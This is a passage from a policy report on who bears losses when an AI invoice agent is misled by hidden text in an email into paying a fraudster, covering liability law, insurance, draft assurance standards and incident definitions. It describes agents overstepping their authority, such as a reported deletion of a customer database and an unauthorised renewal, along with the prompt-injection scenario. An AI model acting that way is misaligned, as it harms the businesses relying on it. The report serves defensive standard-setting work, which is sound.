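The AI Act is the most famous law in this area but probably the least relevant to an invoice assistant. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must manage risks, design for human oversight and make the systems resistant to attack. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the provider's duties.

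Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Paying invoices is not on the high-risk list, so the delay hardly affects an equivalent wholesaler in Dublin. Regulators can fine companies that break the Act, but the fines do not go to victims. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive meant to help people sue over harm from AI.

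The Cyber Resilience Act deals more directly with insecure software. Since 11 September 2026, makers of connected products have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. From 11 December 2027, they must also ship products with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix flaws throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. The vendors-first writers want similar duties. The Act clearly covers a coding agent that runs on an employee's computer, but it may not cover an assistant that exists only as a website, because it covers online services mainly where a product needs them to function.

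The Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is hard to apply to AI agents. If regulators counted a model's tendency to follow planted instructions as such a vulnerability, vendors might be unable to sell any agent that reads email. If regulators ignored it, the Act would not cover the product's best-known flaw. It would be more sensible to assess the whole agent, including the limits around the model, and the Act's emphasis on risk assessment leaves room for this.

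The revised Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation by proving that a defect in a product caused the damage, without having to prove that the maker was careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it and whether it can keep learning after its release. They can presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could help a claimant. Makers of defective components, potentially including model developers, can also be liable, and no contract can exclude this liability.

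But only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical or psychological injury, damage to property, and loss of data. Property used only for business is excluded, as is data used for business. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, the owner could claim the cost of recovering them, but a company whose customer database was deleted, as Replit's agent did to one, would have to rely on its contract. The wholesaler could not use the directive to recover the £2,340 even if it were based in Dublin, because it is not an individual and the loss is neither property damage nor lost data.

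### What insurers exclude and what they now sell

Most businesses bought their insurance before they had agents, and the policies often do not mention AI. A business may not find out whether its policy covers harm caused by an agent until it makes a claim.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. It removes cover for claims based on almost any use, development or deployment of AI.

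These exclusions would affect the wholesaler less than its vendor. General liability policies cover injuries and damage to other people's property, and do not normally pay when a thief takes the policyholder's own money. An exclusion like Berkley's could be disastrous for a company that sells an AI assistant, because it would rely on professional liability insurance to pay a customer who sued.

Crime and cyber insurance policies may cover stolen payments, but American courts have disagreed about when they apply, even where people rather than AI agents made the payments. In *Apache v. Great American Insurance* (2016), an oil company received an email with new bank details for a supplier, called the number on the attached letter and began paying the fraudsters, losing about $2.4 million. A federal appeals court held that the company's computer fraud policy did not apply because the email was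 only incidental to the loss. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), another appeals court required an insurer to cover a manufacturer that had sent about $834,000 to someone impersonating its supplier.

An agent's involvement could help either side. The wholesaler could argue that its loss came much more directly from a computer than Apache's did, because no employee made any decision. The insurer could reply that nobody broke into anything and that the wholesaler's own software sent a valid instruction. Clearer policy wording would avoid the dispute. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording that covers security failures caused by AI and fraudulent payment instructions that criminals send using deepfakes or other AI. That seems to cover a cloned voice on the phone, but less clearly a plain email that misleads the victim's own AI.

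A few insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 for AI that performs worse than its seller promised. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with Lloyd's underwriters that covers legal claims when an AI product makes mistakes, and another start-up, AIUC, began combining insurance for agents with certification. These policies are a good sign, since an insurer has to estimate a risk before pricing it. But liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is legally liable. If the contract frees the vendor from responsibility for the £2,340, the vendor's insurer owes the wholesaler nothing either.

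### Following the £2,340

Suppose the clerk discovers the fraudulent payment a week later, when the packaging supplier asks for its money. The wholesaler ordinarily still owes the supplier £2,340, so it has to pay the invoice twice unless someone else covers the loss. Suppose also that the wholesaler pays its vendor £300 a month, the vendor's terms resemble OpenAI's, and the wholesaler's crime insurance has a £5,000 excess, the part of any loss the policyholder pays.

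| Who might pay | What the wholesaler would need | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | A name, and money still within reach | Nothing after a week |
| The bank | Proof that it never authorised the payment | Probably nothing |
| The packaging supplier | Proof that the supplier's poor security let the attacker in | Perhaps part of the loss |
| The assistant's vendor | A specific promise that the vendor broke | Nothing, or up to £3,600 |
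| The model developer | A duty of care for purely financial losses | Almost certainly nothing |
| The insurer | A policy that covers the fraud | Nothing, because the loss is below the excess |

British banks have had to reimburse many victims of payment fraud since October 2024, but the rules cover only individuals, very small businesses and charities, so a mid-sized wholesaler would not qualify. The bank would also point to *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), in which the UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's instructions, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving them. The wholesaler could answer that no person at the company gave an instruction, but the bank probably has the better argument because the wholesaler issued the payment key and let the assistant use it.

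A claim against the packaging supplier would be stronger if the attacker had taken over its mailbox. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker entered a car dealer's email account and sent false payment details to another dealer, which paid the thief about $736,000. A US appeals court sent the case back for a trial on whether either dealer had been careless and how to divide the loss. That approach is close to the least-cost-avoider test. If a court applied that test here, the supplier would ask why the wholesaler let software pay a new bank account without confirming the account by phone.

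The claim against the vendor depends on how the assistant failed. If the vendor had advertised a hold on payments to new accounts and the hold did not work, the wholesaler could claim for a broken promise, and the whole £2,340 would fall within the £3,600 limit. If the vendor had promised only that the assistant would process invoices, there might be no breach. A promise about a deterministic control is therefore worth more to a buyer than a claim that the model is "secure", because both sides can check whether the control worked.

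English law also restricts what liability a vendor can exclude. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that relies on its own standard terms to limit its liability usually has to show that the limit was reasonable. In *St Albans City Council v International Computers* (1996), faulty software led a council to set a local tax too low, and the supplier relied on a clause capping its liability at £100,000. The courts found the clause unreasonable, partly because the council had been in a weak bargaining position and the supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance. The wholesaler's vendor may be much smaller and uninsured, and the Act may not help if the contract is under foreign law. Anthropic's terms, for example, put its British customers under Irish law.

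Larger losses would change some of the answers. If the assistant had made 40 fraudulent payments before anyone noticed, the wholesaler would have lost £93,600, which is far above its insurance excess and enough to justify a lawsuit. That is also 26 times the vendor's £3,600 limit, so to recover most of it the wholesaler would have to challenge the limit or persuade the insurer that the policy applied.

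### Who gains from preventing the next loss

The wholesaler will probably bear the loss, so it has the strongest financial reason to act. This is reasonable for controls that it can set itself. Requiring staff to phone before the assistant pays a new account takes a few minutes a week, and the wholesaler gets the full benefit. The liability rules also encourage it to keep records and restrict permissions, since an insurer or a court may later ask what it did.

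But the vendor currently has little legal reason to do its part. The £50,000 filter for hidden text, for example, would save customers £200,000 a year in costs. A vendor that considered only its legal liability would build the filter only if it expected to pay more than a quarter of those costs, and under typical terms it would expect to pay almost none.

Competition could make up for this. At £300 a month each, 14 customers leaving for a year would cost the vendor about £50,000 in fees, so it would have good reason to build the filter if it feared losing even 2% of its customers. But so few test results are published and so few losses reported that customers may not be able to punish a careless vendor until after a well-publicised disaster.

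Model developers have somewhat more reason to invest in safeguards than their contracts alone would give them. They compete for large customers who can demand evidence of security, and regulators can fine or sue them. The limits on damages in their contracts also do not bind people who never agreed to them, such as a passer-by injured by a customer's agent. The law therefore gives developers more reason to prevent rare physical injuries than common payment frauds, even though fraud is the more likely result of connecting an agent to an office's bank account.

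Losses are hardest to recover when they are small and spread across many customers. If one attack took £2,340 from each of 500 wholesalers, few would pay a lawyer to recover the money. Anthropic's terms require private arbitration of disputes and, as far as the law allows, waive customers' right to join a class action. If the assistant's vendor used the same terms, the 500 wholesalers could not easily combine their claims. The vendor might then face just a few complaints and cancelled subscriptions over a flaw that only it could have fixed.

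## What a minimum standard would require of vendors and adopters

A lawsuit over the £2,340 could begin only after the money was gone. An assurance standard would apply earlier, setting out what the vendor and the wholesaler must each do and what evidence an outsider could check before the assistant receives a payment key. No standard yet binds both companies in this way, but several published drafts cover some of these requirements.

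### The drafts and their force

The most detailed guidance was published in May 2026 by six cyber security agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate. The agencies advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks. They also list practices for four stages of an agent's life and name the main audience for each. Their term "operators" refers to what this report calls adopters.

| Stage | Main audience | Examples |
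|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity and keys; build in points where a person can interrupt it |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Attack the agent in a test environment; log its actions by default; allow a return to an earlier version |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Start with little access; make the agent stop and ask when it is uncertain |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Monitor tool calls and changes in privileges; hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it |

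The guidance gives vendors and operators the same advice for the last two stages. The wholesaler could not tell from it whether the wholesaler or its vendor should monitor the assistant's tool calls. Companies also face no penalty for ignoring the guidance.

In the United States, NIST has spent most of 2026 preparing guidelines. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, helps industry write its own standards. NIST contributes voluntary guidelines, studies of gaps in existing standards and research on how agents identify themselves. It also called for evidence, and Riggs and colleagues summarised the responses in AI 800-5, a report that sets no requirements. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

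Firmer requirements may come from NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. (An executive order in September required US agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts those controls for one kind of system. NIST has proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. By 20 October 2026, however, the project had published an outline only for predictive AI, such as fraud detectors.

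Incidents have received faster attention. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October, contains ten voluntary practices, ranging from technical limits on agents to notifying the government. The agencies want security staff to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their setup. They wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A company using an invoice assistant with a £5,000 limit is probably outside the main audience.

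Other official work is at an earlier stage. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents to give later standards a common vocabulary, with comments open until 18 December. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. The UN's telecommunications agency is setting up a group on keeping agents identifiable and under human control, according to *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026).

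Singapore's IMDA moved earlier than most, publishing its framework for agentic AI in January and revising it in May. The framework, which is also voluntary, asks organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access before launch, choose the points where a person must approve its actions, test the agent, and give users enough information to use it responsibly.

OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, publishes a list of the ten main risks in agentic applications, including hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges, unsafe components and poisoned memory. A tester can work through the list, but it is organised by risk, so it does not show whether the vendor or the adopter has to deal with each one.

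AIUC-1 goes further than these because outsiders check whether a company complies. The start-up AIUC, which also arranges insurance for agents, launched the standard in 2025. According to ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company, the requirements include limiting the data an agent can reach, keeping each customer's data separate and preventing unauthorised tool calls. The scheme includes adversarial testing, and BSI, the British standards body, audits companies' policies and operational controls.

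The AIUC-1 certificate has gained some important backers since the summer. The Cloud Security Alliance now lets certified companies show an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). In October the AICPA, the American accountants' association, launched a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established kind of audit report on a service company's controls (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*).

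BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments, offers a close parallel to the accounts assistant. It said in November that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A buyer in the wholesaler's position can therefore start asking vendors for the certificate.

An adopter should also ask what the AIUC-1 tests covered. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists outside tests for angry replies, offensive content, bias and high-risk advice, all of which matter more for a customer-service chatbot than for an agent that pays invoices. AIUC's insurance business gives it a reason to be strict, since bad agents lead to claims, but as a certifier it also wants vendors to keep applying.

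*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a method that adopters could use themselves. It scores an agent on 12 dimensions, such as authority, memory and behaviour on failure, from 0 (uncontrolled) to 4 (assured). At level 2, the company has written a rule down. At level 3, software enforces the rule while the agent runs, and at level 4, the company can also produce evidence and replay the decision. *CAGE-1* calls for level 3 or 4 on every high-risk dimension before launch. The method is one author's proposal with illustrative cases, and the paper states that it is not a certification.

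### Ten safeguards and two sets of duties

The table below is a synthesis of the drafts, none of which sets out all the duties listed. The division of duties between vendors and adopters is partly a judgement. Where the drafts give both the same task, each side gets the part it controls. The last column names drafts that support the safeguard in general, though not always the exact duty.

| Safeguard | Vendor's duty | Adopter's duty | Evidence for an assessor | Supporting drafts |
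|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection testing | Attack the finished agent before launch and after each model change; share the results | Test its own setup before connecting live systems | Reports naming the model version, tools, attackers and number of attempts | Australian Signals Directorate; AIUC-1; OWASP |
| Safe defaults | Ship with high-impact tools off; make the agent stop when uncertain | Record who loosened a default, and why | A fresh installation; a list of changed settings | Australian Signals Directorate; CAGE-1 |
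| Agent identity | Support a separate identity for each agent | Register every agent and name its owner; stop using staff logins | The register, compared with the agents actually running | Australian Signals Directorate; CAGE-1 |
| Least privilege | Work with narrow, short-lived credentials | Grant only what the task needs; review it regularly | The permissions in force; an attempt at a forbidden action | Australian Signals Directorate; NIST, NSA and CISA; Singapore |
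| Approval of high-impact actions | Pause the agent and show the real details | Choose which actions need approval; give reviewers time and authority | Test requests; records of approvals and refusals | Australian Signals Directorate; Singapore; CAGE-1 |
| Logging | Record tool calls, sources and approvals where the agent cannot edit them | Keep the logs and compare them with other records | A reconstruction of one past action | Australian Signals Directorate; CAGE-1 |
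| Vetting of tools | List and check the components it supplies | Approve every tool it adds | The approved list, compared with the tools connected | Australian Signals Directorate; OWASP |
| Stopping and rollback | Provide a stop command, cancellation of credentials and a way back to an earlier version | Decide who may stop the agent; practise doing it | A timed drill | Australian Signals Directorate; NIST, NSA and CISA |
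| Repair and notice | Fix flaws; tell customers about them and about model changes | Install updates; recheck permissions afterwards | Dates of past flaws, fixes and notices | Little direct support |
| Incident reporting | Accept reports; warn affected customers and authorities | Tell the vendor and anyone harmed | The incident record; a test report sent to the vendor | NIST, NSA and CISA |

The repair and notice requirement has the weakest support. The six agencies mention patching problems that appear in the logs, but they don't say when a vendor must warn customers about a flaw or a new model. Drafters could borrow a rule for this from laws on ordinary software.

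The drafts agree much more about limits on access. Outside groups have proposed more precise limits in their filings to NIST. For example, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition want people to be able to authorise an agent for one task without exposing their own login, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. They also ask for proof of authorisation that other systems can verify, so that the wholesaler's payment provider could check for itself that the assistant was authorised.

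In most rows, the best evidence comes from a test. A written policy shows what the wholesaler meant to do. Logs are better, but as Sure points out, they record what happened without proving that a limit would have held. An assessor can check this in a few minutes by asking the assistant to break the limit.

### What the accounts assistant would pass and fail

Suppose an assessor visits the wholesaler before any of the limits described earlier are in place and checks injection testing first. The vendor produces the model developer's system card, which reports that 0.5% of attacks succeeded. That fails because the card covers only the model, and nobody has tested the assistant. To pass, the vendor might hire testers to send several hundred hostile emails to a copy of the assistant with a mailbox and a dummy payment system. If four emails led the model to attempt payments and the payment system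 held all four, the assistant could still pass. The test report would need to include the four failures, because another customer's payment system might not hold those payments.

The payment key fails the least-privilege test because it never expires, works for any account and has no limit on the number of payments. The vendor would have to support keys that expire, and the wholesaler would have to restrict payments to accounts in its supplier records. The assessor would then request a £10 payment to an account outside those records and expect a refusal.

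Approval needs a more careful test, and Sure provides a good model. A finance agent receives a request to pay a known supplier $75,000 using saved bank details. Company policy requires a second approval above $50,000, and nobody has given one. The agent may prepare the payment but must not send it, even though its memory shows earlier payments to the same supplier. The system keeps a receipt of who asked, which rule applied and why it held the payment. The evaluator then adds the missing approval and runs the request again, and the payment should go through.

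The second run is worth copying because a system that blocks everything would pass the first. At the wholesaler, the assessor could submit an £8,000 invoice. The assistant passes if it holds the full amount, shows the clerk the real account and total, and pays after the clerk agrees, but fails if it splits the invoice into two payments of £4,000. In its filing to NIST, DocuSign warned of a $1 million renewal going through without a checkpoint, so the test cases should also include a subscription.

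The wholesaler can fail the requirement in this row even if the software works perfectly. For example, if the records show that the clerk approved all of last year's hundred requests, each within five seconds, nobody was reviewing them.

To test stopping and rollback, the assessor might ask the clerk to stop the assistant at ten on a busy morning. The setup fails if the clerk doesn't know how, or if the stop button ends the task but the payment key still works. It passes if payments stop within a few minutes, the payment provider rejects the key, and the clerk receives a list of everything the assistant has scheduled. Payments are harder to reverse than changes to files, because money that has left the bank may never come back. The wholesaler could get most of the benefit of rollback by having the bank release the day's payments at four o'clock, leaving some hours to cancel them.

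### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

American trade associations overwhelmingly want any standard for agents to be voluntary. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, covers more than 80 substantive filings to NIST. Groups such as TechNet and the Business Software Alliance asked for flexible, risk-based guidance. The Consumer Technology Association stressed the economic stakes, citing $450 billion to $650 billion in annual revenue by 2030.

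The companies asking for flexibility have a reasonable case on timing. The six agencies call the relevant standards immature, and a law that required today's best defence might require the wrong one in two years. NIST also has no draft controls for agents that a legislator could copy. But these companies would have to pay to comply with binding rules, while their customers bear much of the loss caused by waiting. A vendor that pays almost none of its customers' losses has little reason to adopt safeguards voluntarily.

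The difference between voluntary and mandatory standards may be smaller than it looks. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary standards seldom stay voluntary in practice. They expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to demand compliance.

This would help some victims more than others. It would do little for the British wholesaler in a negligence claim against the model developer, because the obstacle there is that the loss is purely financial, not that a standard is lacking. It would help more in a contract claim if the vendor had promised in writing to meet the ten duties. The wholesaler would then have the kind of specific promise it currently lacks, although the £3,600 limit on damages would still apply.

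Binding rules would still let a regulator fine a vendor before anyone loses money. The strongest candidates for such rules are duties that are cheap to meet, easy to check and unlikely to go out of date, such as providing a working stop command or giving notice when the model changes. Requirements for a particular defence against prompt injection can be added later.

### Extending old frameworks or writing new ones

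The most common position in the filings is that NIST should add to its existing security frameworks instead of creating a new one. Wallsten and Oh Lam list Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a university research group, among those who support this. The six agencies agree that organisations should treat AI security as part of cyber security. Companies have staff who know the existing frameworks and auditors who can test against them. Most of the ten rows also have close equivalents for ordinary software.

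The objection is that the old controls can miss a failure. An auditor using a conventional checklist might confirm that the wholesaler's payment key belongs to a known system, that it is stored safely and that every payment used it correctly. The £2,340 payment would pass all three checks. The agencies concede that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and NIST's respondents considered its identity guidelines a sound but incomplete basis.

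Extending the existing catalogue has also been slow. NIST published the concept paper for its overlays in August 2025, and 14 months later the overlays for agents were still proposals. But a new framework would hardly have been faster, because it would have needed its own rules on passwords, logs and updates before covering anything specific to agents. It makes more sense to keep the old catalogue and write new text only for the few safeguards that need it, chiefly injection testing and approval.

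Whichever route NIST takes, its choice of design could favour particular companies. Wallsten and Oh Lam give the example of agent identity, where Okta wants agents to have "first-class digital identities" and GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, proposes a naming service tied to them. Other companies would have to build around the chosen design. Wallsten and Oh Lam do not think one firm can dominate the process at present, because the filings came from companies in so many different parts of the market. A standard could reduce the risk of favouring one company by requiring a result, such as an identity that the adopter can cancel within minutes, and leaving the method open.

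### Thresholds or processes

A standard could set a simple threshold, such as requiring that fewer than 0.1% of injection attempts succeed. Buyers could then compare products, and vendors would know when they had done enough.

A low attack success rate is hard to measure. If the true rate were 0.1% and the attempts were independent, testers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A vendor that reported no successes in 300 attempts would have shown only that its rate was probably below 1%. A vendor could also pass by testing with old or clumsy attacks.

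More test attempts would not cover all of an agent's behaviour. *Agent Security RFI*, a filing to NIST, argues that nobody can fully specify that behaviour or test it exhaustively, because neither defenders nor attackers can see where the agent's decisions will change.

Alternatively, the standard could require a process in which the vendor commissions outsiders to run adaptive attacks at set intervals, fixes the flaws they find and publishes the results. This suits a changing threat better, but a company can follow the process carefully and still sell a poor product. The process also produces a lot of paperwork, which auditors tend to find easier to check than the product's security.

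The two approaches suit different parts of the agent. Ordinary software can reliably block payments to unlisted accounts, so a standard can require it to block every one. Sure's level 3 is a threshold of this type. A comparable requirement wouldn't make sense for the model, so several companies that filed with NIST, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, want at least one deterministic layer outside it. For the model, a standard could require regular testing and disclosure. Even without a precise pass mark, a very high attack success rate would be a good reason to refuse certification.

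### The burden on small firms

Wallsten and Oh Lam found only one filing that directly raised the effect on competition. ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut small developers out.

Certification and testing could take a much larger share of revenue from a small vendor than from a large one. Suppose they cost a vendor £40,000 a year, an invented figure. A vendor with 1,000 customers, each paying £3,600 a year, would spend about 1% of its revenue. A start-up with 20 customers paying the same price would spend more than half. Adopters would have a similar problem with paperwork. CAGE-1 has a dozen types of document, including an authority matrix and a register of tools, and Sure allows 90 days to get started. The wholesaler's only IT manager would have to fit this work around other duties.

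Exempting small vendors would be a mistake because a start-up's agent can empty a customer's account as easily as a large company's. It is better to base a vendor's duties on what its agent can do. Sure accepts lighter evidence for agents whose mistakes have minor consequences. A start-up whose assistant only prepared payments for a clerk to release would need much less evidence, and it could add automatic payments once it could afford the tests.

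Larger companies could also take on work that small ones would otherwise repeat. If a payment provider checks account numbers for every customer, vendors don't each have to build the check and assessors don't each have to examine it. The wholesaler could then document its share of the work on one page, stating who owns the assistant, which accounts it may pay, what needs approval and who can stop it.

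### When the certificate outlives the model

An assessor tests one version of a product, and the vendor may change the product the following week. A new model can behave differently with the same harness, and a new tool can give the agent powers that nobody tested. AIUC-1 addresses this with outside tests at least every three months. If the model changed the day after a test, the accounts assistant could make about 2,500 payments before the new model was tested.

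A stricter rule would suspend the certificate at every change until someone had repeated the tests. Vendors could reasonably object that this would discourage improvement. Newer models have generally been harder to mislead, so a vendor that kept an old model to preserve its certificate might leave its customers less safe. Small fixes would also be delayed while the vendor waited for an assessor.

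A workable rule would probably treat the model separately from the limits around it. The certificate could name the model version, the tools and the main settings. A new model would trigger new injection tests. The vendor could begin these with automated attacks before the switch, and outsiders could confirm the results soon after. The payment system's account check does not depend on the model, so a brief test that it still worked would be enough. Deterministic controls like this one still work when the rest of the system changes, which is another practical reason to rely on them.

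A certificate can become just as misleading when the wholesaler changes its own setup. If the IT manager connects a new file-sharing tool, the vendor's mark in the public registry stays the same, but it covers only the product the vendor submitted. The adopter has to reassess what it has added.

### What counts as an incident

Reporting rules need a definition of an incident, and the current US one fits agents badly. It defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or that breaks the law or a security or acceptable-use policy. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the current rules do not suit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

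The wholesaler might have nothing to report about the £1,200 renewal unless it had a policy that forbade the purchase. The assistant had a valid key, nobody broke in and every system kept working.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA proposed a separate category called a control incident. It covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that undermine the operator's explicit or implicit limits. Their examples include unauthorised payments, so the renewal could qualify if £1,200 counts as significant. They also define a near-miss, which would cover an agent that nearly got past its limits.

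The new category excludes prompt injection. The three agencies treat an attacker's planted text as an instruction, so the £2,340 payment would not be a control incident, although it would probably be a cybersecurity incident under the older definition. The distinction helps researchers, because an agent that oversteps on its own needs a different fix from one that an attacker misled. It is much less useful to a clerk who has just noticed missing money, because the clerk may not find the white text for days, if ever, and cannot know which definition applies until then.

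A simpler rule would base the reporting duty on the effect. The wholesaler would report any payment, disclosure or deletion that nobody there had authorised, and the vendor, which can compare reports from all its customers, would work out the cause. A minimum size would exclude trivial mistakes, but it should apply to the total across customers, since 500 losses of £2,340 could each look too small to report.

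The rules should also protect people outside the company. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the American playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The October practices include coordinating with affected parties and setting up a channel for their reports, but both are voluntary and mainly concern companies that train and test agents. A supplier whose invoices leaked from the wholesaler's mailbox would have no assurance of being told.

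NIST has at least recognised the gap. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a November report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, along with plans to update the agency's main incident response guidelines. NIST also intends to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. Without that, the wholesaler and its vendor would have to settle their responsibilities between themselves while the money was still being transferred.
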